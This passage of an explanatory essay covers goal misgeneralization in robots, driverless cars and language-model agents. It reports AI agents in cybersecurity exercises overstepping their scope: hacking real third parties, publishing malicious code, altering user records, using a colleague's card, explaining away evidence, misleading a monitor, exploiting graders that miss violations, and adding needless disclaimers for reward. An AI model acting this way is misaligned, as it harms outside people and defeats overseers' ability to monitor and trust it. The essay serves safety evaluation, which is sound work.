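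Vo and colleagues' remedy uses a separate vision-language model to find the requested item and hide everything else from the policy. Correct refusals rose to about 95%. The remedy may not have changed the policy's goal, because a policy that picks up whatever is visible also gets the right result when only the requested item is visible.

*PerturBot* (2026) describes related habits at other stages of a task. Some grippers closed on nothing and lifted anyway. Some policies carried out the action they had learned to associate with an object even after the verb in the instruction had changed. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing these habits.

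Newer models are better at following unusual instructions. *π0.7* (2026) describes a test called "Reverse Bussing", in which a robot that had learned to put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin had to do the opposite. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. In a second test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed, and it succeeded only with computer-generated pictures of the intermediate steps. π0.7's training data was far more varied than LIBERO and included failed attempts labeled as such.

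The failures of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 may therefore be due as much to narrow training data as to the models' design. Retraining on more varied scenes is the obvious remedy, provided the object positions vary too. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that fixed positions can hide that a policy would grasp the wrong object.

### What simulators get wrong

A robot trained in simulation faces further differences in the physical world. Simulators usually reduce friction to a few constants, although real friction changes with dust, wear and speed. Many handle contact by letting objects overlap slightly and then pushing them apart, which can create forces that no real collision would produce. In simulation, commands take effect at once unless someone adds a delay, and sensors are less noisy than real ones.

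Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that depends on the simulator's errors. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Some seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the floor. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, where the seekers could not use them.

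In both tricks, the seekers and hiders still pursued their intended goals, but by means that would not work outside the simulator. A physical robot with such a policy would probably just fail.

Most failures of transfer from simulation are also failures of skill. An error in simulated friction, delay or sensing usually spoils a movement whatever its purpose. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) identified inaccurate motor models and missing delays as two important reasons why a four-legged robot's simulated gaits did not carry over to the real machine. After they improved the motor model, added the delays and varied the simulated physics during training, the real robot could trot and gallop.

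A robot can learn the wrong goal in simulation if an error in the simulator, such as simulated people who always step out of its way, lets it earn reward by pursuing a proxy. An evaluator can check for this by correcting the error and training the policy a little more. If the robot only lacked skill, it should then return to the intended task. If it moves well but still acts as if people will step aside, the problem is more likely to be its goal.

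### Driverless cars

Driverless cars combine learned components, such as networks that recognize objects, with hand-written rules. A road condition that nobody planned for can therefore lead to a crash even if no learned goal is at fault.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's path.

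The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a hand-written rule then delayed any response for one second. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Within the automated system, the faults were in perception, prediction and the rule that delayed braking, and the findings do not suggest that a learned goal was responsible.

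The Cruise collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 also combined a perceptual error with a hand-written rule. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the maneuver in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and it was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic. It did not account for a person lying low in front of or under the car after a collision. Cruise updated the software so that the car would stay where it was in such a case.

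Pulling over after a minor collision normally makes the road safer, so the rule worked much like a proxy goal. However, engineers wrote the rule, which makes the case closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization. A better view of the pedestrian might have prevented the maneuver, as might a rule requiring the car to locate her before moving.

Waymo's software did not reliably handle freeway ramps or lanes closed for construction, and in 2026 its robotaxis drove into closed construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo recalled the software in June, which affected 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA (2026).

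NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. The car might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it might fail to recognize the construction zone, which is a perceptual fault. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice on six events of that kind, one on April 11 and five on April 19.

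The misplaced priority is the closest of these driving cases to a wrong goal. A car that smoothly enters a closed lane to avoid other hazards still drives skillfully, but it pursues one aim at the expense of another. The description of the defect doesn't show whether that priority came from training or from a weight that an engineer set.

Another Waymo recall, in May 2026, shows more clearly that a car can recognize a condition and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through, and slow down without stopping. Safety engineers have systematic ways of listing road conditions such as floods and closures, but a test also had to check that the car stopped, because a test of flood detection alone might well have missed this fault.

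## Language-model agents

A language model can pick up a proxy goal from a few worked examples, without any reward or retraining. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown before giving the answer.

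The researchers then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns. With one or three unknowns, it correctly asked for the values it needed before answering. But when the user asked for the value of 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" The user typed 6, and Gopher gave the right answer, 8.

The intended goal was to evaluate the expression with as few questions as possible, and the proxy goal was to ask at least one question before answering. The two differ only when there is nothing to ask, and none of the ten examples covered that case. Gopher could clearly do the sum, so this was not a capability failure. The prompt also asked for the value of the expression once all the variables were known, so the instructions were not at fault. Like the robot policies that targeted a scene's old object, Gopher followed the pattern in its examples instead of the written request.

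A pointless question wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Language-model agents can do more harm because they can work for hours, running commands on a computer, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

### Four exercises with a live connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from a target machine. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which models reached real third-party systems during these exercises through a connection left open by mistake.

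The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and did not specify which systems were in scope or where to look for the flag. The same outside company had built all four exercises, and the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | Missing or misdescribed feature | What the model took the situation to be | Outcome |
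|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Live internet | An elaborate simulation of the internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database |
| Internal research model | Live internet; a target that shut down after 24 hours | A sealed replica of the internet that contained other contestants' targets | Got into an unrelated system and downloaded files, then stopped after recognizing a real company |
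| Claude Opus 4.7 | Live internet; a real company with almost the fictional target's name | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded the company's user records and altered some, until it lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Live internet; a broken target and a failed abort command | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |

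Mythos 5 went outside the exercise early, after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions. The other models did so only after their assigned task had stalled. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag before it came across the real company. The research model was making progress when its target shut down on schedule.

The Opus 4.6 version had cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. Like the agent that chopped down its forest, it had created the situation it then handled badly. Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but the command did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

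Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident turned up among them in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing of similar or worse severity. The first stage of that scan looked for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence of how often models would behave like this if more of them had a live connection.

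### How the models read the evidence

These agents write out their reasoning between actions, and this text is the main evidence of how they understood their situation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet were real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one reason was that the model did not recognize the genuine organizations that vouched for the security of its connections, and another was that the systems gave the year as 2026.

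A model's training data ends before deployment, so the model can treat the true date as wrong. The internal research model's reasoning similarly raised the possibility that it was in a sealed replica with a date set in the future. The current date may therefore be an unmodeled feature of almost every deployment, but it matters only when a model treats it as evidence about whether its environment is real.

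Mythos 5 continued to interpret signs of a real internet as part of the simulation. When security companies' automated scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized the real internet by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident (the text returned after each command). The copies saw one output at a time, without the earlier context, and labeled 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the output as likely real in its reasoning for only three actions, or about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and did not address the question for 27%.

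The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model often did not address, and they had not seen the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that statement has some reason to think a realistic website is a good imitation.

However, the false statement does not explain why the model's answers changed during the run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to about 88% of its answers. That figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though evidence of a real internet had been accumulating.

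The system condensed the model's long history twice during the run. Acknowledgments fell after the first time and jumped back to about 40% after the second. Only the jump would make sense if the accumulated context had been biasing the answers.

Acknowledgments rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

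The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) testing whether its internet was real. Separate copies labeled 66% of the evidence from this period as real, whereas the original had labeled 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. Some of the evidence was indeed odd. For instance, a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast.

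When the researchers later asked this model whether it had been biased, it always at least partly agreed that it had, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and decided that the internet was real. Its gap of 66% to 31% is much narrower than Mythos 5's, partly because the figures cover only the period when it was actively debating the question.

The two Opus models made a different mistake. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, yet in 75% it said that it was authorized to access the company's system, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name. It also found user accounts whose names referred to a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left these accounts, so earlier intrusions may have made a real company look more like part of the exercise. When the researchers asked who had granted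 permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1%. Better recognition of the real internet would therefore have helped neither Opus model much, because both were wrong about whose systems were in scope.

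It is unclear how sincere Mythos 5's stated belief was. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The output of such tools is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own.

Anthropic ran the transcript through an AI monitor that reviews agents' work after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's reasoning, sincere or not, misled it into treating everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

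### Does training teach models to expect a simulation?

Anthropic suggests that training may have biased the models toward concluding, when unsure, that they are in a simulation or have no contact with the outside world. Many of Anthropic's training environments fit that description, and the guess would nearly always be right during training.

This would be an example of a feature that training held constant. If nothing a model does in training can harm an outsider, a model that takes care around real systems and one that does not will earn similar rewards. The difference would show only when the models had access to a real system.

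Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes fit this description. They were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks had flaws that blocked the intended solution, and the model fabricated data, reset other accounts or bypassed warnings to try to finish them.

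The websites and applications in these episodes were mock-ups, so the model was right about the setting. But Anthropic objects to treating aggressive actions as acceptable in a simulation, particularly since a model may not be able to tell whether it is in one.

The 0.025% figure is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it might seem, because it includes only episodes in which the model both misbehaved and wrote down the excuse. A model could assume in almost every episode that it was in a simulation and never be counted.

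Other findings are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis:

- The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on. In the affected types of task, it fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training, so reward does not appear to have reinforced it overall.
- Opus 5, a newer model, had a rate of about 0.21% late in its training, yet it took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 when Anthropic re-created the incidents in simulation.
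- All of these models trained largely in simulated settings, which leaves unexplained why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the others.
- The early version of Opus 4.6 never claimed to be in a simulation, and Opus 4.7 generally acknowledged that its target was real.

Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning more broadly, such as arguing that an action followed the letter of a rule while breaking its spirit. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across five models and did not increase over training. It is unclear how closely these relate to the incidents. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

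Flawed training tasks are another possible cause. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from tasks that models could cheat on to broken tasks. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

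This explanation fits the three runs in which the assigned task had stalled. A model that earns reward for finding a way around a broken task learns to keep looking for one, and in these exercises the only places left to look were outside the exercise. Anthropic also now believes it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without some environments that rewarded accepting failure. But neither explanation accounts for Mythos 5's early decision to publish the package, when it still had a plausible route to the flag.

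### A faulty test or a wrong goal

In its first account, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test.) The company said that the models had false information about their surroundings and that it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. It was also cautiously optimistic because its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own after recognizing that a target was real.

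By August 31, Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and the models' alignment. On September 9 it largely withdrew the July interpretation, saying that the models' reasoning had been biased and their behavior reckless. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

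METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate from that investigation and relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report.

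Parts of the incidents closely match Shah and colleagues' account of goal misgeneralization. The models kept their skills and used them purposefully for hours. In a properly sealed exercise, every machine within reach is part of the exercise, so "find the flag on any machine you can reach" and "find the flag without touching outsiders" lead to the same actions. With the live connection, the two goals led to different actions, and the models' behavior fitted the first.

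The models also seem to have been able to pursue the second goal, because clear statements that the systems were real or off-limits stopped most of the attacks in edited replays.

The match with goal misgeneralization is weaker in two respects. Goal misgeneralization requires good behavior in training, but Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems in earlier models, and its search also found some in Mythos 5's training. It is also hard to name a task that the models did nearly as well as possible, since the runs ended with a timeout, a decision to stop, a loss of access and an exhausted budget, and none ended with a captured flag. The evidence that the models were pursuing the flag at other people's expense is therefore less direct than the evidence from the CoinRun agent, which reliably ran to the end of the level, though it is still a natural way to describe what the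 models did.

The instructions were partly to blame. The prompts did not limit where the models could search, and in July Anthropic thought the models probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompts had explained what was in scope. In August, Anthropic reported that it had since asked outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). A model that discovers such a claim is false has no instruction to stay within the limit.

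Anthropic attributes the behavior to recklessness and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. On this view, the models had the right goal but did not limit how they pursued it.

The distinction between a wrong goal and a missing limit depends partly on how "goal" is defined. Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a description of behavior, so in their terms getting the flag and getting the flag without harming anyone are different goals. The distinction still matters in practice, because a model that lacks a limit may need to learn when to give up on a task, and making it better at the task will not teach it that.

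An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, helps separate recklessness from the effects of the false statement about the internet. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

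According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, so the scope was unclear here too. But this kind of behavior evidently does not require falsely telling the models that they have no internet connection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated versions of the exercise, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people, and found similar results in other companies' models. These results are difficult to explain as merely a mistake about the surroundings.

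Mythos 5 is therefore the best candidate for a wrong goal among the four incidents, since it recognized early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then explained away the signs that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, and its main failure was not checking whether it was allowed to attack. The research model misread mixed evidence in the direction that let it continue. The early version of Opus 4.6 is the weakest candidate, because it tried repeatedly to stop and a broken command kept it in the exercise, though it could still have done nothing.

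### Outside security exercises

Anthropic thinks the behavior in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on. Two of the safeguards it tested, both designed for released products, would have blocked much of what happened. Classifiers that detect hacking would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. A filter that checks its coding agent's actions would have caught the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks but would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because that run looked so much like a normal exercise.

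The underlying tendency also appears outside hacking. When Anthropic simulated software and data-engineering tasks that a model could finish only by probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 59% of runs. During its actual training, the model had to buy a ticket and had no credit card of its own, but it had access to a colleague's. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then used it, reasoning that this was a sandbox anyway. The card was part of a mock-up, so no one lost money. An office assistant with the same habit would cause no harm until someone gave it access to a real card.

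A milder example, similar to Gopher's unnecessary question, comes from routine coding work. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some of its training prompts did mention a reviewer, but the model had begun writing the notes on tasks that didn't. The missing feature was the reviewer, and the model's behavior suggested that it was trying to please one anyway.

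This case does not clearly qualify as goal misgeneralization, because it occurred during training and alongside signs that the model was exploiting flaws in its rewards. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty, which is reward misspecification. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model that had learned neither habit.

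## Listing what the training environment leaves out

An evaluator can test for a wrong goal only after working out which features might expose it. Since training results do not reveal them, the search starts from the training environment itself and has four steps:

1. Write down what is true in every training episode. For a language-model agent, the list might begin like this: every task can be solved, everything within reach is in scope, episodes are short, nobody else is present, and mistakes cost nothing outside the environment.
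2. Ask of each constant whether it also holds in use.
3. Where it does not, ask which proxy goals would have earned the same reward while it held.
4. Rank the gaps by how likely they are to arise and how much harm they could cause.

Constants in the training environment are easy to overlook because they seem like background. An evaluator can look for them in the code that generates the environment, where every fixed setting is a candidate, such as the one that put CoinRun's coin at the end of the level. The evaluator can also go through everything the system is able to change and mark what doesn't affect the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path.

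The second step needs people who know the place where the system will be used, because its developers may never have seen it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learned to clean offices and might be dangerous on a factory floor. If nobody knows whether a feature that was constant in training will stay constant in deployment, it should stay on the list.

Two simple methods produce proxy goals for the third step. The first is to drop a condition that training always satisfied. For example, if the agent was allowed to use every payment card in its training environment, "buy the ticket with a card you are allowed to use" becomes "buy the ticket with any card". The second is to replace the target with something that always accompanied it in training, as the end of the level accompanied the coin.

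### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained an office agent to manage one employee's email, calendar, files and small purchases. The agent trained in mock offices that nobody else used, and a program checked the state of the office at the end of each episode.

| Constant in training | How use differs | Proxy goal left open | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a solution | Some requests are impossible | Produce a result that looks finished | Ask for a meeting room when all are taken; see whether the agent says so or cancels someone's booking |
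| Everything within reach is in scope | Saved logins and cards belong to colleagues | Use any access that works | Request a purchase when the only card within reach is a colleague's |
| Episodes last at most 50 steps | Work continues for weeks | Finish this task and leave the clutter | Run many tasks in one office; count duplicate files and forgotten holds on rooms |
| Nobody else is present | Colleagues edit the same calendar | Make the calendar match the agent's plan | Have a colleague move a meeting halfway through the task |
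| Mistakes cost nothing outside | Sent messages reach customers | Try things until one works | Offer two similar addresses, one of them outside the company |
| Everyone may read everything | Some details are private | Give the fullest explanation | Make a medical appointment clash with a team meeting; read the email to the team |
| Only the final state counts | People also care how the work was done | Pass the final check | Forbid the quickest method, and leave the check unable to detect it |
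| The written description is true | Descriptions go out of date | Follow the description and explain away contrary signs | State that outgoing mail is off, then let a real-looking reply arrive |

Some of these proxies have already appeared in training. Besides paying with a colleague's card, Mythos 5 sometimes relied on the final check missing a violation. Anthropic sorted the training episodes in which the model recognized a constraint and then justified violating it. In the largest group, about 42%, the model reasoned that the tests would not detect the violation. In one case, it admitted that force-quitting a program was technically a violation but did it anyway because the grade depended on the final state of the file.

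To rank the rows, the evaluator can multiply three estimates: how often the situation arises, how likely the agent is to follow the proxy in it, and how much harm would result. The second number is unknown before testing, so the simplest choice is to set it to 1 for every row. Suppose a fully booked office comes up in one session in 50 and a cancelled booking counts as 1 unit of harm. That row scores 0.02. If the confusing pair of addresses comes up in one session in 2,000 but a leaked contract counts as 100 units, that row scores 0.05 and should come first. The harm figures are guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

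### Stated operating conditions

Makers of driverless cars already write down the conditions a system must handle, such as road types, weather, places and times of day. They call these conditions the operational design domain. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard ISO 34503 distinguishes this domain, where the vehicle is capable of operating, from the "target operational domain", where its makers intend it to operate. Comparing the two is much like the second step of the listing procedure.

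Several proposals extend the idea to other AI systems. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines a financial agent's domain to include its data, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure, and identifies 52 candidate uses. It also recommends that the agent recognize when a request or resource lies outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or ask for help.

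That last requirement is sensible, but it relies on the judgment that failed in Anthropic's four incidents.

An operational design domain also leaves out two things the evaluator needs. It specifies the conditions in which a system should work, which may differ from those varied in training. Flooded roads, for example, could be inside the domain but absent from training. The domain also doesn't identify which goals would have scored equally well in the surroundings it describes.

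### Unknown unsafe scenarios

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a car has broken, but its specification is incomplete or its technology is limited. ISO lists poor perception and unexpected decisions among the causes, and considers them especially relevant to machine learning.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. The most troublesome scenarios are both unknown and hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how identifying a hazard makes it known, after which a modification can make it safe. Most triggers for wrong goals start out unknown and hazardous, and listing them makes them known.

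ISO 21448 also requires evidence about the scenarios that remain unknown. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, explain that this evidence comes from statistical testing. If an office agent caused harm in one session in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain no harm only about 5% of the time, so finding none is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. But an agent with a million sessions a day could still cause harm in nearly a thousand of them. The argument also fails if the sample does not resemble actual use.

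The ranking can go wrong if it treats related events as independent. The standard forbids this for scenarios and the conditions that trigger hazards in them. Suppose 10% of the office agent's sessions involve a large meeting, and colleagues change the calendar during 5% of all sessions. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.5% of sessions. But if colleagues change the calendar in 40% of the large-meeting sessions, the two coincide in 4% of all sessions, eight times as often.

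The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which makes it less useful for language-model agents. An office agent routinely reads email from strangers, so an evaluator needs to add hostile messages to the list separately.

### Structured hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise when parts of a system interact. Nancy Leveson, who developed the accident model behind it, explains the reasoning in the *STPA Handbook*: an accident can happen even though no component has failed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

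1. Identify the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, including people, programs and AI agents.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration.
4. Work out what could bring each unsafe action about.

In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. According to the study, finding them at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius reports that leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic method of this kind.

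In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a calendar agent that can list and change events and send email. They first identified who had a stake in the agent's work and what each person valued, then turned those values into possible losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private information. The agent could cause that loss by sending an email that mentions why a meeting has moved.

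The medical appointment in the table comes from their example, in which the agent emails colleagues to reschedule a work meeting and reveals the user's appointment. The calendar and email program both work correctly, so testing each tool separately would find nothing wrong. The analysis leads to a requirement that such emails contain only essential details unless the user authorizes more.

STPA suits the first two steps of the listing procedure well, because drawing the control structure brings in people and systems that training omitted. It does not directly address the third step, because an evaluator can know that an email could expose private information without knowing whether training rewarded an agent that tends to send such emails. The analysis also depends on how well the analysts know the system. For Anthropic's exercises, analysts might well have drawn a diagram with no connection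 to the internet.

Precise safety requirements are also hard to write for a general-purpose agent, so Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task. Language models can now draft much of the analysis, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that using them adds new hazards. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description.

### Records of use and paid searches

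Records of real use can reveal gaps that experts would not think of. An evaluator compares training episodes with real sessions on features such as length, the number of people involved and the share of tasks that turn out to be impossible. A feature that appears in 1% of real sessions but in no training episode goes on the list.

The main drawback is that the most informative records may not exist until people are using the system. Reichenbächer and colleagues write, for example, that only customers' own cars can record the moments when a driver unexpectedly takes over. Before a first release, an evaluator can use records from an earlier product or from people doing the same job without AI. Those records will contain the impossible requests and the interruptions, but not the situations the agent creates. Privacy rules may also limit what the developer can keep, and a feature that nobody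 thought to record will not show up in the comparison.

A developer can also pay people to find cases where a model is confidently wrong, and pay more for errors the model made with higher confidence. This directs the search toward errors the model would not flag for review. For an agent, the equivalent is a harmful action it takes without pausing or asking first.

The searchers need realistic tools and permissions, or they will find only errors that show up in conversation. They are likely to keep returning to the kinds of error that earn them rewards, so the number of cases they find is weak evidence of how common each kind is. Many of the errors will come from ignorance. An agent that confidently misreads an invoice has a perceptual problem, and its error would belong on this list only if it had read the invoice correctly and then acted on the wrong goal.

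### Checking the description against the environment

A list based on documents will repeat any errors in them. Anyone working from the prompts for Anthropic's four exercises would have listed "no internet access" as a constant, but the exercises did have internet access. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, and neither company knew about the connection at the time. Testing every possible route to the internet before the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

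Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that a security exercise is isolated before every evaluation. The model being tested should look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to break out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle.

Training environments need similar checks, and someone needs to act on the results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer.

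Transcripts of finished runs are another check because they show what the agent reached. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic extended its scan to training runs and many tests unrelated to security, roughly 481 million transcripts in all. The first pass of this wider scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those more closely. That review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

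This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, though a scan that caught only half of them would still have found all four known ones about one time in 16. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and an AI monitor had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. The first search failed simply because it missed a set of runs. A search like this therefore needs its own inventory of runs, checked against the systems that store the transcripts.

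Other evaluators have begun similar searches. METR (2026) said on August 31 that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its evaluations.

### The combination that pre-release tests lacked

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and none of its security exercises had combined mixed signs of realism with a task that could not be solved within scope. A model that attacks everything within reach harms no outsider if the setting is plainly artificial, and a model whose task has a solution may find it before having any reason to look elsewhere. Combining the two features removes both protections, although Mythos 5 looked elsewhere without waiting for its task to stall.

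It is easy to miss such combinations when listing constants individually. Twenty constants form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to test carefully by hand, so the evaluator can use the ranking to choose among them. In the office example, the evaluator might combine an impossible purchase with a colleague's card, because an agent that can't complete the purchase has a reason to look for another route, and the card provides one.

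There were two further gaps in what Anthropic measured. Before investigating the incidents, it had not closely tracked whether models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterward. Even a test with the right features would have been less informative if nobody had looked for the right behavior.

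Anthropic has since built an exercise with the missing combination, and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents. In the new exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5. Those rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. Still, the exercise made obvious a problem that earlier tests, which lacked this combination, had not revealed.

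### What nobody thought of

A list of what the training environment leaves out cannot include features nobody thought of. Amodei and colleagues doubted in 2016 that designers could identify and penalize every kind of damage a robot might do, such as breaking a vase. For driverless cars, *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that the possible traffic situations are endless and that conditions on the road change over time. Because of those changes, even a complete list would go out of date.

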